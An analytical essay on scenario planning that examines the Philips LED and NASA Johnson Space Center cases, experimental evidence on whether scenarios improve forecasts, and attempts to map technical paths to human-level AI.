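A light-emitting diode (LED) is a semiconductor that glows when a current passes through it. For decades LEDs were mostly red and too dim to light a room, so they were used as indicator lamps. Once researchers had learned to make bright white LEDs, Philips, which had made light bulbs since the 1890s, had to decide what they meant for its business. This history was close to Christensen's pattern of disruption.

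*Converting strategic ambiguity to competitive advantage* (Schoemaker, Day and Rao, 2020) describes how the managers of Philips Lighting interpreted weak signals. They searched widely for the unmet needs of existing and potential customers and proposed several hypotheses about what the signals meant. They then developed multiple scenarios as context for interpreting signals that were still ambiguous. The article recommends that at least one scenario directly challenge the organisation's current thinking.

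An example shows why the hypotheses come before the scenarios. In the 1990s, cities began replacing traffic-light bulbs with LEDs. A bulb maker could have concluded that LEDs suited coloured signals and would not spread to other uses. Or it could have concluded that cities cared more about the cost of sending a crew to change a bulb than about the price of the bulb, in which case offices and factories with high ceilings would adopt LEDs next. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions, so the company could test them by asking building managers what they spent on changing bulbs.

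For a bulb maker, two obvious candidates for the key uncertainties were how quickly white LEDs would become cheap and whether customers would keep buying bulbs or switch to whole lighting systems with sensors and controls. The most threatening combination was cheap LEDs and customers who still wanted only bulbs. Suppose a household has 30 sockets, each used for 1,000 hours a year. With incandescent bulbs that cost 50 cents and last 1,000 hours, it buys 30 bulbs a year and spends $15. With LED bulbs that cost $3 and last 25,000 hours, it buys an average of 1.2 bulbs a year and spends $3.60. The manufacturer loses about three quarters of its revenue from the household, even though each bulb costs six times as much.

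The loss is also easy to miss at first. In the year the household switches, it spends $90 on 30 LED bulbs, as much as it used to spend on bulbs in six years. A manufacturer would see record sales during the changeover. To grasp the technology's full impact, managers would have to look past current sales to the years after every socket has an LED bulb.

In 2005 Philips bought out its partner in Lumileds, a leading maker of LEDs, and in 2012 it launched Hue, a bulb that users can set to any of 16 million colours from a phone. The Art Of's *How Long Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb Industry* credits Hue to two engineers who had eleven months to "make a splash", and to the chief strategy officer, who insisted that the new light should be digital. Management then had to win over a company that had made conventional bulbs for more than a century. Scenarios play no part in this account. It is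 a motivational business story and weak evidence about causes, but it shows how easily the same change can be credited to different people or methods.

Schoemaker and George Day have told the LED story in two ways. The 2020 article presented Philips as a company that had "solved the challenge" of LEDs. Around the same time, they used the story as a warning in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times*, writing that General Electric, Philips and Sylvania "were slow to see the full impact of LED technology". All three had announced that they were leaving their traditional lighting businesses because of low margins, and Schoemaker and Day thought wider scanning might have helped them avoid this.

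Most of the conflict between the accounts disappears if Philips recognised early that LEDs were important but took longer to understand their economics. Buying Lumileds in 2005 shows that the company took LEDs seriously, but not that managers had worked out what would happen to a business built on replacement bulbs once the bulbs lasted for decades. The accounts may also describe different periods (a slow start, then a good recovery) or different parts of the company (an alert LED unit inside a slow lighting division).

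There is still disagreement about whether the outcome was good. Philips floated its lighting division, later renamed Signify, on the stock exchange in 2016. Signify's annual sales fell from about €7.1 billion in 2016 to €6.1 billion in 2024, even though it bought a large American competitor in between. Osram, the owner of Sylvania, sold its general lamp business to Chinese buyers in 2017, and General Electric sold its consumer lighting business in 2020. Leaving a business with thin margins could mean that a company noticed the threat too late, or that it noticed in time and responded sensibly. If LED bulbs were bound to become a cheap commodity, better scanning could not have saved the margins and could only have helped the owners sell sooner, at a better price.

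### Commercial spaceflight

Michael Coats, a former astronaut who became director of NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston in November 2005, asked the center for a twenty-year strategy. Johnson trains American astronauts and controls their flights. The question was what it should do in a world where companies and other countries could also send people into orbit.

The uncertainties were how capable those companies and countries would become. Chermack and colleagues, summarising a 2026 study of the case by Steven González and Loizos Heracleous, report that the set of scenarios the leaders rejected in 2006 included the "integrator" scenario of commercial and foreign partnerships, one that emphasised managing programmes, and one that emphasised excellence in operations.

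The study explains the rejection partly by two biases in judgment. One is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For Johnson's leaders, every example of American human spaceflight was a government one. The other is anchoring, or adjusting too little from the present. A more ordinary reason was the need to fly the remaining space shuttle missions safely, which the director gave as his first priority in an interview that February (Cohen, 2006, *Interview with Michael Coats*). It was reasonable to put this ahead of planning for 2025, three years after the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew.

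The leaders also had good reason to be sceptical. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, a NASA history (Hackler 2014), recounts two decades of disappointed hopes for private spaceflight. Of several commercial projects of the 1980s connected with the shuttle and the planned space station, only one ever flew, a pressurised laboratory module carried in the shuttle's cargo bay. NASA also cancelled the X-33 and the X-34, two experimental spaceplanes it had been developing with industry, before either was finished. In 2006, a leader could reasonably have given commercial crews a 20 percent chance of flying within twenty years. The mistake was to drop the scenario because its probability was low, when a 20 percent chance of losing the center's main job was well worth planning for.

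There was also evidence of a change at Johnson. NASA had set up an office there in November 2005, the month Coats took over, with a fixed $500 million to encourage commercial cargo and crew flights. In August 2006 the office chose SpaceX as one of its first two partners. Kathy Lueders, who later ran NASA's commercial crew programme, recalled in an interview with Defense Media Network that companies answering the 2006 request for cargo services had already brought ideas for carrying people. The agency was also familiar with scenario planning, and its own strategic plan included a section of scenarios for the years after 2016 (NASA, 2006).

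González was deputy head of Johnson's Advanced Planning Office, which ran the exercise. The blog he wrote there survives, and because it dates from before any commercial spacecraft had reached the space station, it shows that the 2026 study did not invent the commercial scenario after the fact. In *Is it time to start the Federation?*, González (2009) wrote that the scenario work begun four years earlier had pointed to a crowded low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometres up where the station flies, in which NASA could rely on others and concentrate on going further. He had also applied Christensen's theory to the agency, asking how it could consider alternatives while holding on to fifty years of success.

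The posts differ from the later account on the rejection, though. In December 2008 González wrote that the planners had asked the center in the summer of 2006 to choose between competing in a crowded low orbit and leading an international team of governments and companies beyond it. He wrote that Coats chose to lead and had been sharing that strategy with his managers for two years. The posts don't mention a rejection at a retreat, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because an official writing on a NASA website had good reason to leave out his superiors' refusal. Both accounts could also be true if the director liked the idea and his managers did not. Still, the later account makes a better story, with short-sighted leaders and scenarios that prevail in the end, which is a reason to read it with some caution.

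The posts also contain expectations that proved wrong. In 2008 González cited Chinese plans to land people on the Moon by 2024 and Russian plans to send people there by 2025, but neither country did so. The new competition came mainly from American companies, one of which had been receiving money from an office at his center.

Commercial flights have since taken over the route to the space station. After the last shuttle flight in 2011, American astronauts depended on Russian rockets until SpaceX launched its first crewed flight to the station on 30 May 2020 (Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues, 2023, *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility*). SpaceX has flown regular crews there for NASA ever since. It controls the capsules from California, whereas Johnson Space Center controlled the shuttle. In 2021 SpaceX sent four private citizens around the Earth for three days with no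 professional astronaut aboard, and in 2024 another private crew made the first commercial spacewalk. NASA's *Commercial Space* lists private missions to the station among the agency's programmes and names SpaceX and Blue Origin as its providers of lunar landers.

Other parts of the commercial future have gone badly. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) counts Boeing alongside SpaceX as a provider of crew transport, but Boeing's first crewed flight in 2024 had such serious thruster trouble that NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts returned with SpaceX nine months after they had left. Private space stations are further behind. CSIS's *NASA Changes Course on Commercial Space Stations* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NASA said the business case for building them did not make sense and the companies could not have one working any time soon. Johnson's doubters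 were wrong about transport but have so far been right about stations. A scenario that treated "commercial space" as one development would have missed this difference, just as the biomedical grid missed the gap between cheap sequencing and new cures.

It is unclear how much the scenarios changed at Johnson. The center's recent strategy, published by NASA, aims to make it the hub of human space exploration and the preferred partner for human spaceflight, which sounds much like the integrator. In their 2023 article, however, Heracleous and colleagues drew on 70 interviews and more than 1,500 pages of documents to explain NASA's commercial turn. They cite a budget that shrank from 4.5 percent of federal spending in the 1960s to under 0.5 percent by 2021, the retirement of the shuttle, and many small changes that spread through the agency once they had proved successful. Heracleous co-wrote both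 this explanation and the one based on Johnson's scenarios, and this broader one does not rely on them.

John Saiz, another NASA veteran, offers a rival explanation for the cultural changes. In an interview published as Clio's *What big law can learn from NASA about building resilience* (2026), he traces them to the Columbia accident. The loss led managers to ask whether success had blinded them, and they responded with new leadership training and an Inclusion and Innovation Council. In 2008, González described what appears to be the same council and wrote that its plans overlapped heavily with his own team's. Both men may be right, in which case nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

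The habit did not clearly take hold across the agency either. In 2021, NASA's safety advisers urged it to develop a vision of at least the next twenty years that included alternative scenarios (NASA, 2023). Coats had asked for something very similar at Johnson sixteen years earlier.

### What the cases can prove

All three accounts come from people with a stake in them. Schoemaker led the biomedical project and wrote about it. Govi Rao, a co-author of the Philips article, had been an executive at the company. The Johnson study is an autoethnography, a method in which researchers use their own experience of a group as evidence, and González helped to run the exercise it describes. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, such as what people said at a retreat. But they also know how events turned out, and memory tends to make a scenario that came true seem more prominent than it was among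 all those discussed.

Organisations whose scenarios didn't help have little reason to write an article, so favourable accounts would appear even if the method had no effect. Suppose that people who run an exercise publish a favourable account 90 percent of the time if it helped and 60 percent if it made no difference. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should then raise the chance that it helped from 50 to 60 percent after one such account, and to 77 percent after three independent ones. But these three are not independent, because Schoemaker also co-wrote the article on Philips and the introduction to the journal issue in which the Johnson study appeared.

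The larger problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the scenarios. In lighting, Philips can be roughly compared with General Electric and Sylvania, which faced the same technology. All three left the traditional business, which suggests that the economics of a long-lasting bulb mattered more than anyone's planning. But this is weak evidence, because there were only three companies and they differed in size and in how early they invested in LEDs. A researcher could also compare Johnson with NASA's other centers. Johnson was not alone in turning to commercial partners, since Kennedy Space Center in Florida leased a former shuttle launch pad to SpaceX in 2014. If centers that had never seen the integrator scenario changed as much and as early as Johnson did, the scenario probably had little effect.

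Larger samples do not automatically solve this problem. Day and Schoemaker base their advice in MIT Sloan Management Review on research covering 118 companies. They report that the most vigilant companies were more systematic about deciding where to look and how to explore. But looking systematically is close to what "vigilant" means, and good management could again explain both the scanning and the success.

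One well-documented case is still enough to show that something is possible. The Johnson posts show that planners inside a large agency described a crowded, partly commercial orbit years before a private company carried anyone there. Cases can also suggest which conditions matter. Johnson chose its team from outside the leadership and got original scenarios that the leaders refused to adopt. Schoemaker and Phadnis report that Shell's later scenarios belonged more to senior leaders and had a much deeper effect, though they were perhaps less farsighted. If that trade-off is general, an organisation has to choose between surprising its leaders and giving them scenarios they will use. Two cases cannot show that it is general. To find out, researchers would have to give similar groups of managers different scenarios, or none, and compare their decisions.

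## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgment

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students. They also found a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but firms that are already strong may be more likely to use it.

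### Confidence and uncertainty

Schoemaker reported the earliest of the three student studies in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). MBA students chose a strategic issue, forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share, and put a range around each forecast to show their uncertainty. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

Schoemaker saw the wider ranges as a benefit because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Suppose a student is 90 percent sure that a product's market share will be between 18 and 22 percent. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about nine in ten of her ranges will contain the true figure, but most people do much worse. A range of 14 to 27 percent would be more likely to contain it. Wider ranges are not always better, since a range of 0 to 100 percent is always right but useless. The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened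 their ranges only because they had thought about the question for longer.

*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) did use a control group and seemed to find the opposite. In the study, 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast a quantity such as world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make people less confident than reading one.

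The two results can both be right. The tasks differed, because Schoemaker's students worked on issues they had chosen themselves. Kuhn and Sniezek also distinguished between confidence, meaning how sure people feel about a forecast, and uncertainty, meaning how far from the forecast they think the truth could be. A student who has read two detailed accounts of Chicago's future may feel better informed, and so more confident, while also accepting that the murder rate could turn out very different from the forecast. The number and type of scenarios did affect participants' uncertainty. Asking people whether they feel more confident after a workshop therefore tells organisers little about whether their ranges have improved.

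Seeing one scenario can also distort people's forecasts for another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming either a best or a worst case. Their forecasts changed when they had also seen the opposing scenario, although it described a different world and so logically should have made no difference. A sales manager might expect to sell 120 units in a boom, for example, but raise this to 140 after reading about a slump. Planners who present scenarios side by side, as most do, should expect people to exaggerate the differences somewhat.

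### Three field experiments with transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues studied whether scenarios affect experienced people making real decisions. They worked with American public agencies that were planning freight transport for the next thirty years, and held three workshops using scenarios written for the project. A state transportation department brought 16 possible investments, an ocean port brought 15, and a federal agency wanted to choose a funding strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The participants, invited for their expertise, included owners of haulage companies, transport executives from large firms and government planners.

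A few days before each of the first two workshops, participants filled in a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one scenario, keeping the mix of occupations similar across groups.

On the morning of the workshop, each group discussed what its scenario would mean for the region's freight. Each member then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They filled in the questionnaire again before lunch. In the afternoon, everyone watched videos about all the scenarios, and the groups explained their votes to each other. Participants then looked for robust investments and answered the questionnaire a third time.

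Many judgments changed over the whole exercise, but overall confidence barely did. At the state department, 55 percent of 343 judgments changed, while the share that people held with the highest certainty stayed at 46 percent. At the port, almost 70 percent of 285 judgments changed, and average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with scenarios. People who answer the same question twice, several days apart, often give slightly different answers, and even a small change in certainty counted as a changed judgment. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of certainty and the state department's had four, which may be why the port recorded more changes. A control group would have shown how much answers vary without scenarios, but the researchers could not use one because the agencies needed every expert's advice.

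The direction of the changes is more informative, because it shows that the scenarios, or the discussions about them, moved experts towards judgments that suited the future they had just considered. After the morning session at the port, experts had changed 288 of 404 judgments, with 47 percent of the changes favouring the investment and 53 percent going against it. When the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, 39 of 62 changes (63 percent) were favourable. When the group had found it wasteful, 48 of 70 changes (69 percent) were unfavourable. Results at the state department were similar.

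This shows that scenarios influence experts, but it is less clear that they improve experts' judgment. The questionnaire asked about the real region over the next thirty years, and each expert saw a randomly assigned scenario. Seeing a scenario that favours a rail line does not make the line a better investment. Some of the change in experts' answers may reflect learning, since a scenario can bring to mind a use for the rail line that an expert had overlooked. But an expert who sees only one scenario may give it too much weight, which is a good reason to show people the whole set.

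Experts who were most certain at the start changed their judgments least often. At both agencies, they changed about 36 percent of their judgments after a single scenario, while about 70 percent of the less certain judgments at the state department changed. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that very confident people may dismiss a scenario that conflicts with their expectations. A simpler explanation, they point out, is that someone who already supports a project with complete certainty cannot become more favourable to it. If confident people do resist, scenarios have the least effect on the senior managers who most need to hear an unwelcome message, like the leaders at Johnson Space Center.

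### The shift towards flexible investments

The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer plans they can change later. For each type of infrastructure, such as ports or border crossings, the experts chose one of four funding strategies. These ranged from the least flexible, committing to specific projects, to the most flexible, setting money aside for that type of infrastructure without yet deciding what to build.

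The 27 experts made 351 choices before the workshop and 351 after seeing all the scenarios:

| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4: money set aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is the best experimental support for Schoemaker's advice to combine scenarios with strategic options. A planner who has seen a port expansion succeed in one scenario and fail in another has a concrete reason to delay the final commitment.

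The result is less certain than it would be with 351 independent choices, because each expert made 13 of them and someone who likes flexibility will tend to choose it repeatedly. A fall of 15 percentage points is equivalent to about four of the 27 experts changing all their choices. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible strategies, so after a day of hearing that the future is uncertain, the experts could have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for.

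Flexibility is also not always worthwhile. Half the choices were still for specific projects, and Phadnis and colleagues think urgency may explain this. American civil engineers had recently graded the country's roads as poor, and an expert who believes a road needs rebuilding in every scenario has no reason to wait.

### Framing and decision style

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested whether scenarios reduce framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are worded differently. A manager shows this bias if she approves a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but rejects one that "loses 400 of 600 jobs". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the bias. It also led to better decisions than the usual strategic planning tools.

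The framing result is the more convincing of the two because the researchers could measure an actual error. Two descriptions of the same plan deserve the same answer, whatever the future holds. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the researchers relied on the students' own assessments of decision quality. Students who have just used an elaborate method may overrate the decision it led to.

Self-assessment is a bigger problem in research on decision style, the way a person habitually makes decisions. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) used a questionnaire to survey 170 participants in scenario projects before and after the work. On a five-point scale, average scores rose from 2.91 to 4.02 for intuitive decision-making and from 2.85 to 3.57 for relying on other people's advice, but fell from 3.78 to 2.71 for rational decision-making.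 Participants also reported less procrastination and fewer snap decisions. In a comparison group of 44 people who did not take part, the only significant change was a rise in procrastination.

These are large changes, but it is hard to say whether they are improvements. The questions on rational style include whether people double-check their sources before making decisions. If participants really did this less afterwards, the workshops had a worrying side effect. Lifelong habits rarely change in a few workshops, so it is more likely that the answers were influenced by workshops where imagination and teamwork had just been praised. The groups also differed from the start. The comparison group scored only 2.97 for rational style and was made up of people willing to fill in the questionnaire twice. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge the lack of random assignment and the reliance on self-reports.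 Chermack had also written the version of scenario planning they were testing.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Evidence that scenarios can do harm begins with a simple fact about probability, which is that adding detail to a story can only make it less likely. Suppose a planner at NASA in 2006 tells a story in five steps:

1. The agency pays a company to develop a rocket.
2. The rocket works.
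3. It delivers cargo to the space station.
4. NASA agrees to put astronauts on it.
5. They arrive safely.

If each of the five steps in a scenario has an 80 percent chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The whole scenario will probably not happen, even though each step is likely. The same arithmetic applies to any long chain of events, including AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress.

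People often think a detailed story is more probable than one of its own parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983 with the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

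Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, because an invasion supplied a reason for the break. Menand explains in the New Yorker article *Everybody's an Expert* that two independent events with chances of one in three and one in four will both happen only one time in twelve. But people often feel that events are more likely to occur together when they fit together in a story, as the events in a good scenario do.

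It would also be a mistake to dismiss a scenario's ending because the full story is unlikely, since other events could lead to the same ending. Astronauts could have reached the station on a commercial rocket in some other way, for example if a company had paid for the development itself. If these other routes had a combined chance of 10 percent, the ending would have had a 43 percent chance, compared with 33 percent for the full story.

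### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock, Schoemaker's co-author on taboo scenarios, spent about two decades scoring political experts' forecasts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory. Since scenario exercises encourage people to think like foxes, Tetlock might have expected them to improve everyone's forecasts.

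Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. After the Canadian exercise, the average total was 158 percent, according to Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006). Each future became easier to picture and therefore seemed more likely, but the experts did not lower their probabilities for the others.

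Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. According to LeCompte's review of the book, the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and it grew with the amount of detail. Foxes took each scenario seriously, whereas hedgehogs could dismiss any that did not fit their theory. Foxes who knew Canada well could probably also think of more reasons why a scenario might happen.

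An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to correct. The last column shows each probability divided by 1.58, which brings the total back to 100 percent.

| Canada's future | Before the exercise | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays united | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest stays together | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| Quebec leaves, the rest breaks up | 10% | 32% | 20% |
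| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The rescaled probabilities are logically consistent, but the chance of a united Canada has fallen from 70 to 50 percent without any new evidence. When Tetlock's team pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, as in the first column, while foxes tended to move towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise, as in the last.

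Canada stayed united, so the original probabilities were more accurate. A common way to score a forecast is to add up the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. A perfect score is 0. The first column scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14, and the last scores 0.38.

Tetlock's results on accuracy also suggest that scenarios made forecasts worse, but LeCompte describes the evidence as limited. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6 to 49.4 percent. If Quebec had left and the rest of Canada had stayed together, the original probabilities in the example would have scored 1.14 and the rescaled ones 0.78, so the exercise would have appeared to help. A handful of outcomes cannot show whether scenarios generally make forecasts worse. The totals above 100 percent are much stronger evidence of harm, because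 they are wrong whatever happened to Canada.

Tetlock also found a benefit. Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and exercises that took them back through the conditions of the time partly corrected these memories. But when the experts went on to consider imaginary histories, their probabilities again added up to more than 100 percent, and foxes again made the largest errors.

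### When one bias offsets another

The same effect may explain both the evidence that scenarios improve judgment and the evidence that they harm it. Schoemaker thought that scenarios offset one bias with another. A vivid story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely than it should, which counteracts overconfident people's tendency to ignore such outcomes.

Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance, and reading a scenario about it adds 15 percentage points to anyone's estimate. The scenario would correct an overconfident manager who began at 5 percent, but it would push a careful forecaster from an accurate 20 percent to 35. If scenarios work this way, they should help people who have barely considered an outcome and harm those who had already judged it well. That would also explain why scenarios did the most damage to the judgment of Tetlock's foxes, the better forecasters. Planners could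 check this by asking people for their probabilities before showing them any scenarios.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report that they could not reproduce Schoemaker's result in a similar experiment. They also count the work of Phadnis and colleagues as a failure to reproduce it, but this is weaker evidence because the transport experts in that work rated their certainty about a yes-or-no recommendation, while Schoemaker's students gave ranges for a quantity. Kuhn and Sniezek's results suggest that one of these measures can change without the other. Tetlock's exercises show that imagining a future can inflate the probability people give it, but it is unclear whether this reliably widens their ranges.

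The article by Derbyshire and colleagues is mainly a defence of experiments, which are rare in this field. They note that there are at least 23 ways to construct scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them. Sceptics reply that a laboratory removes the office politics, long discussions and changing markets that are essential to scenario planning. Derbyshire and colleagues compare the method to a treatment that combines drugs with social support, where doctors can test each part separately and then test whether the combination does better, even if the full effect depends on both. They recommend using case studies to suggest how scenarios work and experiments to check whether the suggested cause has any effect.

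Derbyshire and colleagues also argue that researchers should repeat an experiment with different groups and methods, because a result that appears only with one kind of workshop is weak evidence about scenario planning in general. Schoemaker (2023) commented on the article in *Exploring scenario planning through controlled experimentation*, and Salo did so in *On the Boundaries of Experimental Research on Scenario Planning*. In their reply, Derbyshire and colleagues mention that their project included three controlled experiments.

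### Testing long-range accuracy

Most of these experiments recorded what people thought or chose soon after using scenarios, without comparing it with what later happened. The students in Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment made forecasts that run into the 2040s, and the transport agencies were planning for about the same period. Scenarios may therefore have improved or worsened these judgments without anyone knowing yet.

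The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that Tetlock helped lead, could be a model for a better test. Its researchers gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, and scored their predictions against events. The scenario training covered the forces behind an outcome and its best and worst cases, and taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent, the rule that Tetlock's experts had broken. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, and a short lesson on scenarios is very different from working through a full set of them.

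In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in national borders. The study did not test scenarios. A similar one could do so at little extra cost by giving a random half of the experts a set of scenarios before they answered, although the 25-year results would arrive too late for most decisions about AI.

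## Maps of the technical paths to advanced AI

Forecasters can learn something about a distant technology by checking the steps towards it as they happen. Several researchers have therefore tried to map what AI systems would have to learn, and in what order, before they could match people at most work.

### The 2009 workshop

In October 2009, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel brought a group of researchers to the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with the broad range of abilities that humans have. They wanted a series of milestones along a path that everyone accepted. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reports that 13 experts took part, all chosen because human-level AI (HLAI) was their main research topic.

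The group did agree on a goal, taken from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field. He had proposed that AI would reach human level when general-purpose, teachable systems could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. To define milestones short of that goal, the group drew on child psychology. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) places seven milestones on a grid with two axes. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from a baby's first movements to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books and calculators.

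| Milestone | What a system would have to do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games, including ones its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller |
| Preschool learning | Show a young child's range of abilities, as a robot or a virtual character in a preschool |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the primary-school reading curriculum, including picture books, and pass the children's tests |
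| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a story as a film, or a film in words |
| School learning | Keep up with a real high-school class, and get on with the other students, through an avatar on a screen |
| Wozniak test | Enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee without physical help |
| Nilsson test | Do most of the tasks that people do for pay |

Each of these "scenarios", as the workshop called them, is a test in a particular setting, not a description of a whole future. The coffee test is named after Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that any robot would ever pass it.

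The experts could not agree on a path between the milestones, because each tended to favour a roadmap built around their own research. Those who worked on deep learning (training large artificial neural networks) or on robots that develop like children often wanted to start with perception and movement and add language later. Those who worked on logic preferred to start with language and reasoning. Adams and colleagues did not put the milestones in order, so that the map would suit every approach.

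The deeper cause of the disagreement was that nobody knew how intelligence works or which parts of it are essential, according to a participant's account, Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. Intelligence might rest on a few powerful principles or on a jumble of unrelated tricks. The disappointed organisers later compared human-level AI to the peak of a mountain range, with many routes up and no way to tell from the bottom which is easiest.

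### Half of a map

Ten years later, Ross Gruetzemacher and David Paradice, both then at Auburn University, concluded that roadmapping was the wrong technique for mapping paths to advanced AI. A technology roadmap works well when an industry agrees on what it is building and what parts it needs, as chip makers did when they coordinated their work on smaller transistors. AI researchers had not agreed on a starting point or a list of parts. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought a useful map would show many routes that cross and rejoin, more like the streets of a sprawling suburb than a motorway.

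Their main evidence was a single case, the failure of the 2009 workshop. The same 13 people would probably have disagreed about a network too. But a group can at least record rival routes side by side on a network, whereas a road forces it to choose one.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice also estimated that AI's advances in video games had covered 43.75 percent of the 2009 map, and that new language models brought the total to "arguably" more than half. Since 43.75 percent is exactly 7/16, they seem to have counted sections of the diagram. They warned that it would be extreme either to treat such figures as a realistic measure of progress or to ignore them.

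The estimate was too generous by the workshop's own rules. The milestone required one system to learn games its developers had never seen, but the famous game-playing systems of the 2010s had practised at enormous length on the games they played. Adams and colleagues had also warned against passing a list of tests with separate specialised programs joined by a simple switch, but the estimate combined some systems that played games with others that read text. Area on the diagram is also a poor measure of the work remaining, because the Nilsson test alone covers most of the economy.

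### Scenario network mapping

Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed replacing the roadmap with scenario mapping, their name for a group of techniques that link many small scenarios in a network whose arrows show cause and effect. These techniques set no fixed limit on the number of scenarios. They preferred scenario network mapping, which Dennis List introduced in 2005. It typically links 30 to 50 scenarios, while ordinary scenario planning uses 2 to 8.

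List's building block is the event tree. Participants write an event on a large sticky note, then put its possible causes on smaller notes to the left and its possible results on the right. Suppose one group writes "AI writes reliable software", with "large collections of public code" on the left and "faster AI research" on the right. If another group has put "faster AI research" at the centre of its own tree, the facilitator joins the two trees with a ribbon, and keeps joining trees until the network covers the wall. Participants can also break any note into smaller ones. Reliable software, for example, requires planning, writing and testing. List called this the holonic principle, meaning that each item is a whole in itself, a part of something larger and a system of smaller parts.

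Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, adapted the technique into four half-day sessions for 15 to 20 experts:

1. The experts map the technologies and milestones that led to current AI.
2. One group works forward from the present while another works backward from several visions of AGI.
3. The whole group connects the two halves, votes with stickers on the most important items and looks for gaps.
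4. The group settles the final map and adds a layer of milestones that would show progress along each path.

Working from both ends is a sensible way to find missing steps. If the forward group stops at "AI that completes a week of programming" and the backward group at "AI that chooses its own research questions", the next session can focus on the steps between them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice tried the process once, with early-career AGI researchers, and recommended further trials.

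A network can represent far more futures than a small set of scenarios. Suppose a map has five stages with six technologies in each, and any technology in one stage can lead to any technology in the next. Its 30 nodes form 6⁵ = 7,776 paths. Planners are therefore less likely to leave out the true path, but no one can test a plan against thousands of futures. Like the four biomedical scenarios, a map that dense is also hard to prove wrong. To get a forecast from it, someone has to decide which arrows matter most.

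### Cognitive maps and fuzzy cognitive maps

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, used cognitive maps in the 1970s to draw what decision-makers believed about cause and effect. An arrow with a plus sign means that one thing increases another, and an arrow with a minus sign means that it reduces it. If export controls reduce a country's supply of computing power (−), and computing power increases its AI capability (+), then the controls reduce its capability. But the controls may also lead its engineers to find more efficient algorithms (+), which would increase capability (+). The map then has one path that reduces capability and another that increases it, and the signs don't show which effect is larger.

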